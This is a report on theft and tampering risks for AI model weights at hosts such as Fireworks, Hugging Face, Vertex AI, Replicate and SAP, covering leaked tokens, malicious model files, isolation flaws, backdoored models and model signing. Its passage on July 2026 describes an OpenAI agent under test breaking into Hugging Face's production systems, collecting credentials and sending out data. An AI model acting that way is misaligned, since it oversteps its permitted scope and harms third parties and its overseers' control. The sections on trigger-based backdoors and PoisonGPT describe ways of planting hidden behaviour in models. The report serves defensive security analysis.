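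The network limits would probably have helped Cursor most, because a key issued to Fireworks would have worked only from Fireworks' own machines. The limits would have been less effective against the intruder of 24 October, who was already running a program on a Fireworks development machine. If that machine was on the permitted network, the key would still have worked.

The suspension of dataset transfers makes bulk copying harder for anyone who holds a customer's password. 杨 mentions no similar restriction on downloading finished models. A permanent ban on these downloads would be unpopular, but a host could require a second person to approve them.

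Some customers may have expected more protection from "zero data retention", an arrangement under which the host doesn't store prompts and answers. Fireworks applies it by default to Inference, Training SDK and Nexus, the three products where the company found no effect from the breaches. An account-wide setting is also available but is off by default. EconoTimes' *Fireworks’ Enterprise ZDR Setting Leaves Existing Batch Files in Place* (2026) reports that this setting blocks new file uploads that require storage but doesn't erase batch files already uploaded, which the customer has to delete separately.

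Zero retention can do little for weights in any case, because a host can delete a prompt once it has answered it but has to keep a model for as long as it serves it. Fireworks AI's *Data security* lists models, datasets and adapters among the files that the company encrypts, but encryption in storage offers little protection against someone with internal credentials that the storage system accepts. Hardware that keeps weights unreadable to the host's own staff and software would address this weakness more directly.

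None of the measures can recover a stolen copy. It is hard to judge whether they would keep the same attacker out, because Fireworks hasn't disclosed how its internal credentials were compromised. A stolen laptop, a password in a code repository and a dishonest employee would each require a different remedy.

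## Stolen tokens and intrusions at Hugging Face, 2023 to 2026

Fireworks runs models for its customers, while Hugging Face mainly stores and distributes them. Most Hugging Face repositories are public, but a company can keep a fine-tuned model in a private one that only its own staff and programs can open. In 2023 and 2024, security researchers twice showed how an outsider could have reached private models. In 2026, an intruder spent more than two days inside Hugging Face's internal systems.

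### Tokens left in public code

A program needs an access token to download or update a private model. Hugging Face grants the token's permissions to anyone who presents it, so a developer who publishes code containing a token gives those permissions to anyone who finds it.

Lanyado (2023), in *+1500 HuggingFace API Tokens were exposed*, describes how the security startup Lasso searched public files on Hugging Face and the code-sharing site GitHub in November 2023 for tokens that developers had exposed in this way. The tokens have a recognisable format, so a text search can find them. Hugging Face offers a function that identifies a token's owner and permissions, which Lanyado used to discard invalid tokens and work out what the others could access. He found 1,681 valid tokens, which gave access to the accounts of 723 organisations, including Meta, Microsoft, Google and VMware.

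A stolen token's permissions determine what a thief can do with it. Read permission lets the holder download files, including those in any private repository the token covers, which is enough to steal a model. Write permission lets the holder upload, alter and delete files, so an attacker can put different weights under the owner's name. Anyone who then downloads the model gets the substitute, and the owner's own servers may download it too. Hugging Face's ordinary write tokens can also read, so they allow both theft and replacement.

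Lanyado found that the tokens of 655 users had write permission. Of these, 77 could change an organisation's repositories, and the rest could presumably change only their owners' personal ones. TechTarget's *Exposed Hugging Face API tokens jeopardized GenAI models*, however, described all 655 as organisations' tokens.

Lasso had full access to the accounts behind Meta's Llama 2, EleutherAI's Pythia and BigScience's Bloom, three well-known model families. Their developers already offered these models for download, so replacement was a greater danger than theft. The models had millions of downloads, and other companies build on them. Lanyado confirmed write access to Meta's account by creating a repository there called "test". Lasso could also have altered 14 popular datasets, which would have changed the behaviour of models that other people trained on them.

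For the owner of a private model, read permission is the main concern. Lanyado writes that Lasso was able to "steal" (his quotation marks) more than 10,000 private models, but the only private model he describes downloading is one from Microsoft. The larger figure seems to count the models that the tokens gave access to. Many of these were probably abandoned experiments or lightly changed copies of public models, so it's hard to say how much valuable work was at risk.

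Lanyado downloaded the Microsoft model with a type of token that belonged to a whole organisation rather than an individual user, and that Hugging Face had declared obsolete. SecurityWeek's *Major Organizations Using ‘Hugging Face’ AI Tools Put at Risk* reports that these tokens had lost write access but not read access. Hugging Face's Python library rejected them at login, but it runs on the user's own computer, so Lanyado could alter the check. The company's servers still accepted the token for downloads. An owner who knew the tokens were obsolete might reasonably have thought a leaked one was harmless. Hugging Face fixed the flaw after Lanyado reported it.

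Several of the large companies, including Meta, Google and Microsoft, revoked their tokens the day Lasso told them. Hugging Face invalidated all the tokens Lasso had found, but told TechTarget that they were exposed because users had posted them. It also promised business customers finer control over permissions and said it was working with GitHub to keep valid tokens out of public code. Lanyado argued that Hugging Face should itself search for leaked tokens and revoke them, as GitHub already did with its own. He had a good point, because users often don't know they have leaked a token, and the company that issued it can check it and cancel it at once.

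None of these accounts describes a theft using the leaked tokens, but this is only weak evidence that none took place. The tokens were in public files, where anyone could have found them with the same search, and, as at Fireworks, downloads with valid credentials don't stand out.

### Model files that can run code

In February 2024, the security company HiddenLayer described a weakness that came from the way developers save models and didn't depend on anyone publishing a token.

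PyTorch, a widely used toolkit for training models, traditionally saves them with Pickle, a Python tool for storing data. A Pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding the saved data, and these can call other functions on the computer. An attacker can therefore add instructions that read passwords or download malicious software. These instructions run when someone loads the model, before it processes any text.

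Hugging Face developed the Safetensors format to remove this danger. A Safetensors file contains the weights and a description of how they are arranged, but no instructions to run, so the loading program only reads the numbers into memory. The format doesn't protect against altered weights, because an attacker can save a substitute model as a Safetensors file and it will load normally.

To encourage the change, Hugging Face offered a conversion service. A user entered the name of a repository, and the service loaded the repository's PyTorch file, saved the weights in the new format and sent a pull request, a proposed change that the owner can accept or reject. These pull requests came from an official account called SFconvertbot. Anyone could enter the name of any public repository, so owners received pull requests they hadn't asked for.

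The converter itself had to load Pickle files from strangers. HiddenLayer's *Hijacking Safetensors Conversion on Hugging Face* explains that code hidden in a submitted model ran inside the converter and could change how it worked. HiddenLayer prepared a model whose code disabled one of the converter's checks, which compared the sizes of the old and new files. The live service processed this model and issued a pull request. HiddenLayer also made the service contact a web address outside Hugging Face. An attacker could therefore run code on the service and send data out of it.

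The most useful data for an attacker to take was probably SFconvertbot's token. The converter's source code showed that the token was in an environment variable, the same kind of setting that an intruder later read at Fireworks. HiddenLayer deliberately didn't take the token, so the conclusion that it could be stolen is an inference, but a strong one. An attacker with the token could have sent pull requests to any repository from an account that owners trusted. The bot had already made 42,657 contributions. It had also sent the only pull request that Google had accepted on one of its image models, which had 3.8 million downloads in a month.

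An owner would still have had to accept a malicious pull request. But a model file is a huge collection of numbers, so a person can't spot sabotage by reading it. To detect it, the owner would have to convert the original file separately and compare the results with a program.

Private models were more directly at risk. To convert a private repository, a user had to give the service a token that could open it. Malicious code left in the converter could have collected the token and used it to read every private model available to that user. The attack would work only if the code kept running after the attacker had left. HiddenLayer tested this on its own imitation of the converter, hosted on Spaces, Hugging Face's service for running users' programs. The researchers replaced part of the program, reloaded the page and found that their change was still in effect. The real converter would probably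 have behaved the same way, but HiddenLayer didn't try this on the live service or take any user's token.

HiddenLayer warned Hugging Face before publication so that the company could close the converter or add safeguards, but didn't report which the company did. HiddenLayer also said someone might already have misused the converter. It found no sign of tampering in the Google model, but didn't say the same of the others.

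Hugging Face announced wider changes three months later, after a separate incident. According to its *Space secrets leak disclosure* (2024), the company had detected unauthorised access to Spaces and suspected that someone had read some of the tokens and keys users stored there for their programs. It revoked some tokens and emailed their owners. It also added a key management service for the stored secrets, improved its system for finding and cancelling leaked tokens, and abolished organisation tokens, which made activity easier to trace.

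The most important change for owners was that fine-grained tokens became the default. ITPro's *Hugging Face issues warning after detecting 'unauthorized access' to its Spaces platform* explains that the owner chooses which repositories such a token covers and what rights it grants. The disclosure doesn't mention the converter, but these tokens would have made a hijacked converter much less useful to a thief, because a user could have given it access to only the repository that needed converting.

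Users can still download dangerous model files from Hugging Face. According to DeepLearning.AI's *Some Models Pose Security Risk*, the site usually flags a suspect model rather than removing it, and people who download it do so at their own risk.

### The intrusion of July 2026

In July 2026 an intruder got into Hugging Face through a dataset. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported that a malicious dataset had run code on a worker, one of the programs that process the datasets users upload.

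*More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier on Security, 2026) quotes Hugging Face's later account of the two weaknesses involved. The first concerned HDF5, a scientific data format in which a file can refer to data stored in another file. The intruder made such a reference point to files on the worker's own machine, and the worker returned their contents, including its source code and the tokens and other secrets in its settings. The second concerned templates, which are texts with blanks for a program to fill in. The worker executed commands hidden in a template in the dataset's configuration, which let the intruder run programs inside Hugging Face.

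The intruder was an AI agent that OpenAI (2026) was testing on hacking tasks and that was apparently looking for the solutions.

The agent entered Hugging Face's production systems on Saturday 11 July, and the company cut it off on Monday 13 July. In those two and a half days, it took control of the machine running the worker, collected credentials and moved into several internal clusters. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, a commentary on the company's findings, lists an internal database and a small set of source code repositories among the things the agent reached. It also obtained write permissions and opened a stored secret that contained 136 keys. Hugging Face's controls blocked 84 other operations against its stores of credentials and keys.

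The agent sent its results out through Hugging Face's own interface and through datasets it controlled. Users routinely upload and download datasets on the site, so this traffic would have been harder to notice than a connection to an unknown server.

In its first notice, Hugging Face said that the intruder had accessed a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. It said it had found no evidence of tampering with public models, datasets or Spaces, and that its published software was clean. It was still checking whether customers' data had been affected. The notice did not rule out theft of private models, since a thief can copy a model without tampering with anything.

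According to the fuller account of 27 July, the only customer content the agent had accessed was five datasets, whose names and files suggested a connection to the hacking tasks. The agent had also read some records of searches on the dataset server. If the account is complete, the agent took no private models.

This account is credible because Hugging Face compared its own system records with some of the agent's logs, which it recovered from the outside server the agent had used as a base. The company reconstructed about 17,600 actions from the two sets of records. Forlini (2026) reported in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* that most of them failed. Investigators rarely see an intruder's own logs, and the published accounts of the Fireworks breaches mention nothing similar.

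Hugging Face could decode most but not all of the agent's encrypted material, so some uncertainty remains. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* also notes that the company found no bulk copying from its database on the machines it examined, which doesn't prove that no data left its systems.

Hugging Face wanted to use AI models to analyse the logs for its investigation, but Anthropic's models refused much of the work because the logs were full of attack commands. The company switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese model with public weights, and ran it on its own machines. This also kept the credentials in the logs inside the company. A business that expects to investigate a theft of its models would benefit from having such a model ready.

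Private models may have escaped theft mainly because the agent was searching for something else. In two and a half days, a thief could have copied many adapters. It is unclear whether the credentials the agent collected would have given access to customers' private repositories. Hugging Face advised users to replace their tokens as a precaution, which suggests it couldn't yet rule this out on 16 July.

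Hugging Face was also quicker than Fireworks to tell customers what had happened. It admitted at the start that its assessment was incomplete, and published detailed findings 14 days after removing the intruder. Fireworks published a comparable update more than a month after discovering the first intrusion.

After the intrusion, Hugging Face closed both routes into the worker, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced credentials. It also set stricter rules for what may run on its clusters and changed its alerts so that serious ones reach staff within minutes on any day, presumably because the agent had been active over a weekend.

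### Limiting what a token or a file can open

The three cases differ a great deal in how far the outsider got and in how much anyone is known to have taken.

| Case | Way in | Permission gained | Evidence of loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token search, November 2023 | Valid tokens in public files | Read access to private models; write access through 655 users' tokens | Lasso downloaded one private Microsoft model as a test; no known theft |
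| Conversion service, February 2024 | A model file that runs code when the converter loads it | Ability to run code in the converter, and probably to take tokens | No known theft |
| Intrusion, July 2026 | A malicious dataset | Control of internal machines, credentials and some write permissions | The agent accessed five customer datasets and some internal data; no known loss of models |

The token search exposed by far the most private models, although it required the least skill. Tokens with narrower permissions would have prevented most of that exposure. A program that runs one model usually needs only read permission for one repository. If a token limited to that permission leaks, a thief can copy that one model but can't replace any.

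Tokens should also expire quickly. Developers may forget a token in old code, where it keeps working until someone revokes it. A token that lasts an hour would almost always expire before a stranger found it. Expiry helps less against an intruder already inside a machine, like the agent of July 2026, because it can collect each new token as it arrives.

Scanning for leaked secrets is still necessary because people continue to publish them in large numbers. *Scanning 7.6 Petabytes of HuggingFace Training Data for Secrets* (Ayrey, 2026) reports that the security company Truffle Security checked every public dataset on Hugging Face and found 221,303 working credentials in 6,003 of them. The credentials included keys for cloud storage and databases, so the total doesn't show how many could open private models. A company can scan its code and datasets before publishing them, but it should also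 revoke any token that leaks, because someone may already have copied it before the file is deleted.

In the other two cases, the programs that opened files from strangers needed better isolation. Hugging Face ran its converter in a sandbox, a restricted environment that limits the damage a program can do. But the sandbox contained the bot's token and had internet access, so malicious code could steal the token and send it out. Two years later, the dataset worker also had secrets in its settings. A safer design would split the work between two programs. The first would open the untrusted file without secrets or network access, and pass on only the converted weights. The second would hold the token and upload the result without opening the original file.

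Companies that fine-tune models face the same problem, because they regularly download other people's base models and datasets. They should prefer Safetensors files, and test files in any older format on a machine with no tokens and no access to their private models.

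## A malicious model that could copy others on Google's Vertex AI

Hugging Face's dataset worker ran a stranger's code by accident, but companies that run models for customers often do so on purpose, because a customer's model may include its own program. Unit 42, the team that Fireworks later hired, found two flaws that arose this way in Vertex AI, Google's service for training and running models, and described them in *ModeLeak* (November 2024). Google has since renamed the service Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform, according to The Next Web's *Google just launched its agentic enterprise play* (2026).

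A Vertex AI customer keeps its data and models in a project. Training and serving run in separate projects that Google owns and dedicates to that customer project. Programs there must open files without a person logging in, so they use service accounts, which are identities with their own permissions. A program can get an access token for its service account from the machine it runs on. Cloud software depends on this, but anyone who controls the program also gets the account's permissions.

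### Custom training jobs with too many permissions

A custom job is a training program that the customer supplies and Google runs. By default, these jobs used a service account that could create, read, change and delete any storage bucket (a container for files) in the customer's project. The account could also access every table in BigQuery, Google's data analysis service. Unit 42's researchers submitted a job that let them control the running program. They then took the account's token and opened files that were supposed to be off limits.

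The researchers needed only the permission to create custom jobs. Google's ready-made Editor role includes it, according to Google Cloud's *Agent Platform access control with IAM*, so many people in a company may have it. A dishonest employee, or a thief with an employee's password, could have used a training job to copy or overwrite any model in the project's storage. To prevent this, the job's account should have had access only to the buckets for the job's own data and results.

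### A deployed model that could read the others

The flaw in model serving was more unusual because the attacker didn't need an account in the victim's project. Unit 42 describes an attacker who puts a harmful model in a public repository and waits for a company to try it.

A model on Vertex AI comes with a settings file that specifies a container image, the packaged program that runs the model. The researchers exported an ordinary model, replaced its container image with one that opened a connection to them, and imported the result. They did not need to change the weights, so scanning the weight files would not have detected the attack, and using the Safetensors format would not have prevented it.

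The program started when the researchers deployed the model, and it gave them a token for the service account that Google used to serve predictions. This account had only read permissions, and their attempts to create, change or delete anything failed. But it could list three clusters (groups of machines that run containers) and get credentials for them, which revealed the project's other deployments. The researchers could then download the container images of all the deployed models.

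Google also kept copies of the deployed models in its own buckets, and the account could read these too. Some contained adapters for fine-tuned language models. Google had disabled the export button for such models in its console, but this did not protect the stored files.

Each stage of the attack involved a permission that should have been absent:

| Stage | Permission that should have been absent | Who could remove it |
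|---|---|---|
| A team imports a public model | Permission for ordinary staff to upload models (`aiplatform.models.upload`) to the project that holds the company's own models | Customer |
| The team deploys it | Permission to deploy models there (`aiplatform.endpoints.deploy`) before anyone has checked them | Customer |
| The container obtains service credentials | The serving account's permission to get credentials for other clusters and download other deployments' images | Google |
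| Stored models and adapters become readable | The serving account's permission to list and read other deployments' buckets | Google |

The bucket permission was the most damaging. A container needs some credentials to load its own model, but it doesn't need to read other people's models.

Google fixed both flaws before Unit 42 published its research, but Unit 42 doesn't describe the fixes. The researchers attacked only their own test project and mention no real theft.

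Unit 42 singled out the adapters as an especially valuable target. Adapters are small, hold the specialised part of a model and often work with a public base model. The researchers don't name the base models used in their test. The disabled export button may suggest that the base was one of Google's private models, in which case a stolen adapter would have been of little use outside Google. An adapter holds weights rather than training records, so Unit 42's warning that adapters contain sensitive data is somewhat overstated, although the complete model may reproduce parts of those records.

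### Separation between customers at Hugging Face, Replicate and SAP

Both Vertex AI flaws exposed models within a single customer's project. In 2024, the cloud security company Wiz examined three hosts where one customer could access other customers' property. In each case, the researchers signed up as ordinary users and submitted a model or job containing their own code.

Hugging Face lets users try out a model on its servers. Researchers at Wiz uploaded a private model as a Pickle file with hidden commands. Hugging Face scanned such files and marked dangerous ones, but it still ran them. A common weakness in the setup of Amazon's clusters let the researchers take on the identity of the machine running their container and read secrets from the shared cluster. Wiz concluded that an attacker could have reached other customers' private models. In a shorter summary, Wiz says the researchers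 did reach them, but the full report demonstrates only access to the secrets.

The same investigation covered Hugging Face's Spaces service. While Hugging Face was building a program for them, the researchers could connect to a shared store of container images and had permission to download and overwrite all of them. This weakness let attackers read and alter customers' programs, whereas the one in model serving threatened to let them read private models.

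Replicate, a smaller host, sent customers' requests through a central queue. Wiz's *The risk in malicious AI models* (May 2024) explains that a customer's container shared its network connection with a trusted Replicate program that used this queue. The traffic was unencrypted, so the researchers could read it, and they could insert commands into a connection where the program had already logged in. They redirected a request to their own server, received both the prompt and the answer, and showed that they could change the answer.

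The flaw therefore allowed an attacker to read and alter prompts and answers, but not weights. The attacker could also have sent queries to customers' private models, which would be useful for distillation.

Replicate had known that its internal traffic needed encryption, but it admits in *Shared network vulnerability disclosure* that it thought the isolation of its containers gave it more time. It had overlooked the shared network connection. On 2 February 2024 Replicate removed the network privileges that the attack required, and by 20 February it had encrypted the internal traffic from its model containers. It found no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw.

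SAP AI Core, where companies train and run models with their business data, had the most serious problems. SAP restricted each job's network access with a proxy, a program that filters traffic, but exempted the proxy's own traffic. Wiz's *SAPwned* (July 2024) reports that a job could escape the filter by running under the proxy's user number. It could then reach several internal services that required no password. Some stored customers' code and training data in folders sorted by customer number. Wiz used another, which installed software, to gain administrator rights over the whole cluster.

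An administrator could read and alter other customers' models and datasets. Wiz also obtained customers' credentials for other cloud services, so the damage could have spread beyond SAP. Wiz found a way around the first fix, made in February 2024, after 12 days. SAP completed the fixes in May, and Wiz reports that no customer data was compromised.

### Similar faults in 2025 and 2026

Some later attacks exploited the software that connects containers to GPUs. *Breaking Out Of The AI Cage* (Ben-Sasson and Riancho, 2025) presented a flaw in NVIDIA's Container Toolkit, which many hosts use for this purpose. The toolkit checked a list of file locations for safety and then attached them to the container one by one. Attaching one could change where the next one pointed, so a malicious container image could pass the check and still gain access to all the files on the host's machine.

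The consequences depended on what the host kept on that machine. At Replicate, the researchers found a password that let them into the central queue again. At DigitalOcean, they found credentials for a cluster of more than 700 machines, which gave them access to customers' models, source code and secrets. NVIDIA has fixed the flaw, but each host had to install the update.

The service account behind the custom-job flaw was still a security risk on Vertex AI in January 2026. *Double Agent* (Shparaga and Hasson, 2026) examined clusters that run Ray, a tool for spreading work across many machines. Google attached the same account to these clusters by default. The console also linked to a command line with full control of the main machine, and the link worked even for people with the Viewer role, which is meant to be read-only. A viewer could take the account's token and use it to read and write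 files in the project's buckets. Google replied that the service was "working as intended", though it passed the report to its product team.

AI agents on Vertex AI had a related problem. Unit 42's *Double Agents* (March 2026) reports that the default account of a deployed agent could read every bucket in the customer's project, which would include any models stored there. In response, Google explained its use of accounts more fully in its documentation and advised customers to supply their own service accounts.

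*Pickle in the Middle* (Hadad, 2026) demonstrates the closest parallel to the malicious-model flaw. Hadad used a language model to help search Google's code for weak points. When a customer uploaded a model, Google's software temporarily placed it in a storage bucket with a predictable name. The software checked whether the bucket existed but not who owned it. An attacker could create the bucket in advance, receive the customer's model and replace it in the roughly 2.5 seconds before Google read the file. The customer would then unknowingly deploy the attacker's model.

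Once Hadad's replacement model was running, it obtained a token for the same serving account that Unit 42 had used in 2024. The account could still read other deployments' files, including a complete model with its weights. It is unclear whether Google's earlier fix had missed the buckets holding these files or a later change had exposed them again.

Google changed its upload software in March and April 2026, first adding a random string to the bucket's name and then a check of who owns the bucket. Neither change affects what the serving account can read. Google Cloud now tells customers to rely on this account only to read the files of the model it serves. That may mean Google has narrowed the account's permissions or plans to, but it doesn't guarantee that the account can't read anything else.

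Google's chatbot service, Dialogflow CX, also lacked separation within projects. SC Media's *Google Cloud Dialogflow CX vulnerability allowed AI agent hijacking* (2026) reports that the security company Varonis found that all the chatbots in a project ran their custom code in one shared environment. An attacker who could edit one chatbot might therefore control the rest, read their conversations and steal credentials. Google's logs would have shown almost no trace of the attack. Google patched the flaw between April and June 2026.

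Most of these researchers work for companies that sell cloud security, and they chose which services to examine, so their results are a poor guide to whether Google's service is less secure than Amazon's or Microsoft's. The findings about Vertex AI do suggest that Google tends to close specific attack routes fairly quickly but is slower to reduce the default permissions that make those routes useful to attackers.

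### What customers can control and what only the host can

Keeping models in separate projects is probably a Vertex AI customer's best protection. In both ModeLeak flaws and in Hadad's attack, the stolen token gave access to models connected with one customer project. A company that tests imported models in a project containing nothing valuable would therefore lose little if one were malicious. Unit 42 similarly recommends keeping development and testing separate from live services.

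Customers can also replace Google's default service accounts with their own for a training job or a deployed model, and grant each account only the permissions it needs. A training job might get read access to one dataset and write access to one bucket for its results. The protection has gaps, because the default account still downloads container images, and Google's own service account still handles access to storage and BigQuery when a model processes queries in batches.

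Employees' permissions need similar limits. Google Cloud recommends custom roles because the ready-made ones often include more permissions than a person needs. Uploading models, deploying them, exporting them and creating custom jobs each have separate permissions, so a company can let many people upload models but only a few deploy them. Companies that use Ray should also check who has the Viewer role, since Shparaga and Hasson showed that it can allow much more than viewing.

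Checks on imported models have to cover the container image and settings as well as the weights. A cautious team could take only the weights, in Safetensors format, and run them with an image it already trusts. Checking a model before upload would not have stopped Hadad's attack, because the swap happened after the upload. Hadad advises customers to update Google's software and specify their own bucket for uploads.

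Hosts are largely responsible for keeping customers separate from one another. Customers can't encrypt the traffic inside a host's network, put passwords on its internal services or update its GPU software. Calcalist's *Wiz uncovers security flaws at AI-as-a-Service platform Hugging Face* reported that after the Hugging Face research, Wiz's head of research, Shir Tamari, urged hosts to isolate customers' models and divide up their internal networks. Ben-Sasson and Riancho advise hosts to use virtual machines as well as containers. Virtual machines are simulated computers with their own operating systems, and are harder to break out of.

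A customer can ask whether a host does this, or pay for machines that nobody else uses. Even then, the host may send requests from different customers through a shared queue, as Replicate did.

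## Replaced weights and signed model files

Many of the weaknesses described so far would have let an attacker replace a model as well as copy it. A stolen write token was enough to do this at Hugging Face, and the hijacked conversion service could have sent altered weights to any owner willing to accept them. Copying a model takes some of its commercial value, but replacing it can hurt the owner more because the attacker then controls what customers read under the owner's name.

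Customers would soon complain about a crude replacement, so a careful attacker would start from the owner's own model and change how it behaves on only a few inputs. For example, a coding model might write sound programs except when a comment contains a certain phrase, which makes it leave a security hole. Engineers call this hidden behaviour a backdoor and the phrase that sets it off a trigger. Verma and Patel write in *Exploiting Trust in Open-Source AI* that backdoors are nearly invisible to static analysis, which examines files without running them. Running the model is also unlikely to reveal a backdoor unless the tester happens to try the trigger.

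### One altered fact in a public model

In 2023 the security company Mithril Security altered GPT-J-6B, a public model with 6 billion weights from the research group EleutherAI, so that it named Yuri Gagarin as the first man on the moon. Huynh and Hardouin explain in *PoisonGPT* that they used Rank-One Model Editing, a published method for changing single facts without retraining. The method treats a matrix inside the model as a lookup table that maps a subject to facts about it. It then calculates a correction that maps one subject to a different fact and changes the other mappings as little as possible. The correction has the same form as a rank-one adapter, so a few tens of thousands of numbers can describe it.

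The edited model answered other questions normally, and its accuracy on the ToxiGen benchmark differed from the original's by only 0.1%. ToxiGen tests whether a model recognises hateful statements, so it was unlikely to detect a mistake about the moon. The result supports the claim that a routine safety benchmark would miss the edit, though a history quiz with the right question would have found it. The attacker has the advantage because they choose which fact to change, and nobody can test every fact.

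Mithril published the model on Hugging Face under the name "EleuterAI", a misspelling of EleutherAI. Hugging Face disabled the repository after Mithril announced what it contained. In comments preserved by the AI Incident Database, Huynh said that the people who downloaded the model probably knew about the edit and that probably no one had used it in production. Mithril was also preparing to launch a tool for certifying where models come from, so it had a commercial reason to warn about the risk.

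Criminals have since used imitation successfully. In 2026 HiddenLayer found a Hugging Face repository, "Open-OSS/privacy-filter", that posed as an OpenAI release. AI-Radar's *A Sophisticated Attack Undermines Trust in Public LLM Registries* reports about 244,000 downloads before its removal, though the attackers may have inflated the number. They used malicious software rather than altered weights to steal passwords from Windows computers.

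### Old account names with new owners

A model with an imitated name fools only people who don't look closely at the name. In 2025, Unit 42 showed how an attacker could use the correct name.

Programs fetch a model from Hugging Face by its author's account name and the model's name. When an author deleted an account, anyone could register the account name again. An attacker could then upload a different model under the old model name, and programs written to fetch the original would load the new one.

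When a model's author deletes their account, programs that load the model stop working, which might warn someone before an attacker registers the abandoned name. Unit 42 found a variant that is harder to notice and can follow a company takeover. The old company transfers its models to the buyer's account, and Hugging Face redirects requests from the old address to the new one. The old company then deletes its account. If an attacker registers the old name, the redirect breaks and programs start to load the attacker's model without any interruption.

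Large cloud providers passed the problem on to their customers. Google's Vertex AI offered selected Hugging Face models for direct deployment and marked them as verified, but several were listed under account names that no longer existed. Unit 42's researchers registered one of these names, uploaded a model containing hidden code and deployed it through Vertex AI, which gave them control of the container that ran it. They did the same through Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry and obtained the permissions of the service running the model. Kaggle, Google's site for data scientists, also listed models under abandoned names. A search of GitHub found thousands of code repositories at risk because they referred to such models, but Unit 42 describes no real attack.

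The researchers put code in their test models to prove that the cloud had loaded them. An attacker could have delivered altered weights by the same route, and a scanner for malicious code would not have detected them.

Google now scans daily for models whose authors have gone and blocks their deployment. Unit 42 considers the underlying problem unsolved for anyone who fetches models by name alone. It advises developers to keep checked copies of important models in their own storage and to search their code, including default settings and comments, for old model references. It also recommends pinning, or requesting an exact version by its identifier. Hugging Face derives the identifier from the repository's contents, so an attacker who takes over the name can't in practice offer different files under the same identifier.

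Pinning protects only against later changes. It doesn't show whether the files were the right ones in the first place (Nesbitt 2026, *Signing is for the bad days*). To check that, the user needs evidence of who published them.

### How model signing works

In June 2025 the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, published a common format for signing models. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, describe a procedure with five main steps:

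1. The owner's software computes a hash of each file, a short number that changes completely if even one weight changes. Nobody knows a practical way to make a different file with the same hash under current methods such as SHA-256.
2. The software lists all the files with their hashes.
3. It signs the list with a private key, a secret number that only the owner holds.
4. It saves the list and the signature in a separate file next to the model, which leaves the model's own files unchanged.
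5. Before loading the model, the user's software checks the signature with the owner's public key, recomputes the hashes and compares them with the list. It refuses the model if anything differs.

The user must also specify whose signature to expect, because someone who takes over an abandoned account can sign a malicious model with their own key, and the signature will be valid for that key.

A single signature over the whole list is safer than one over the weights alone, because a model also depends on its settings and on the templates that arrange users' messages. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes an attack that changes these smaller files after the owner has signed the weights. According to the paper, signing and checking every file would prevent it. An owner who distributes an adapter should also include the base model's hashes, because the same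 adapter on an altered base is a different model.

*Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from CoSAI, an industry coalition for AI security, recommends signing a model as soon as training ends, because an insider could alter the weights before publication. It also recommends checking the signature again immediately before loading the model into memory. Hadad's attack on Vertex AI replaced the model file in the few seconds after a customer uploaded it and before Google read it. Only a check by Google's software when it read the file could have caught the replacement, so a customer who signs a model also needs a host that verifies the signature.

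If a private key leaks, a thief can use it to sign anything. Sigstore, an open-source signing service, avoids long-lived keys. According to Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML*, the training program identifies itself through an ordinary login system and receives a certificate that is valid just long enough to sign one model. Sigstore records the signing in a public log. Users can verify the signature years later because the log shows that the certificate was valid when the model was signed, and the owner can watch the log for signatures it didn't make.

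This moves the risk from the key to the login. On 3 December 2026, *No, not RSA-2048*, by the software security company Chainguard, disclosed a flaw in Sigstore that could have let an attacker with one stolen login token go on signing files indefinitely. Sigstore's certificates normally last about ten minutes, but the service accepted a malformed public key for which one fixed signature fits every possible file. Because the signature never changed, a timestamp showing that it dated from those ten minutes would also fit files made much later. Chainguard reported the flaw on 22 November, and Sigstore's developers released fixes the same day. Users remain exposed until they install them.

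Some model repositories may sign model files on the owner's behalf. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes a prototype at Kaggle that automatically signs each upload with the uploader's identity. Developers would hardly notice the signing, which should help adoption, but an attacker with a stolen upload token would probably get the signature too. Nesbitt's *Signing and Attestations Across Package Registries* (2026) found this weakness in registries for ordinary software, where a release made with a stolen token gets the same signature as a real one.

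A signature made in the owner's training system is better evidence, but it fails if the attacker controls that system. In December 2024, for example, the first malicious releases of the software project Ultralytics came out of the project's own release process and carried valid signed statements of origin. The attackers uploaded a later batch with a leaked token, and these releases had no such statements, which helped investigators tell the two batches apart.

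### Adoption by late 2026

NVIDIA has gone furthest in signing its models. According to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*, it has signed every model of its own in its NGC catalogue since March 2025. The catalogue marks signed models with a badge, and anyone can check them with free software. IBM signs its Granite models but calls the feature experimental and warns that it may change. Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025) still labels the OpenSSF software "alpha", meaning an early version.

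Signing seems to be uncommon elsewhere. In August 2026, *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* reported that developers on open model repositories rarely sign the complete set of files. TechInformed reports that the NSA and partner agencies abroad advise organisations to check digital signatures and keep a registry of verified model versions.

Practical obstacles explain part of the delay. *Why Johnny Adopts Identity-Based Software Signing* (2025) reports interviews with 17 security practitioners about Sigstore. The practitioners found it easier than managing keys, but had trouble fitting it into existing systems and worried about privacy. Privacy matters to a company with a secret product because an entry in a public log could reveal that a new model exists. The OpenSSF format allows such a company to use a private copy of Sigstore or its own keys.

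### Limits of a valid signature

A valid signature doesn't mean that the weights were harmless when the owner signed them. If Mithril had signed PoisonGPT, every check would have succeeded. If an attacker alters the training data or a checkpoint before the signing step, the owner will unknowingly sign the sabotaged model. Signatures on old versions also remain valid, so an attacker could replace the current model with an earlier one that has a known weakness, unless the user's software requires a particular version.

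Signing also does not stop copying. CoSAI lists the detection of unauthorised distribution among signing's benefits, but its example is a company that publishes a model under another producer's name. A thief usually wants to present the weights as original work, and can discard the signature file to do so. The log may still help the real owner in a dispute over who had the model first, because it shows that the owner held those exact files by a certain date.

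A signature on a file doesn't prove that a host is running that file. The host could verify one model and load another, and a customer who only sends queries wouldn't see either step.

### Testing a service through its answers

The host itself might switch models to save money. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) describes services that quietly run a cheaper model than the one they advertise and bill for. A customer can't inspect the weights, but can compare the service's answers with those of a trusted copy of the advertised model. The comparison has to be statistical, because language models generate text partly at random and seldom give the same long answer twice.

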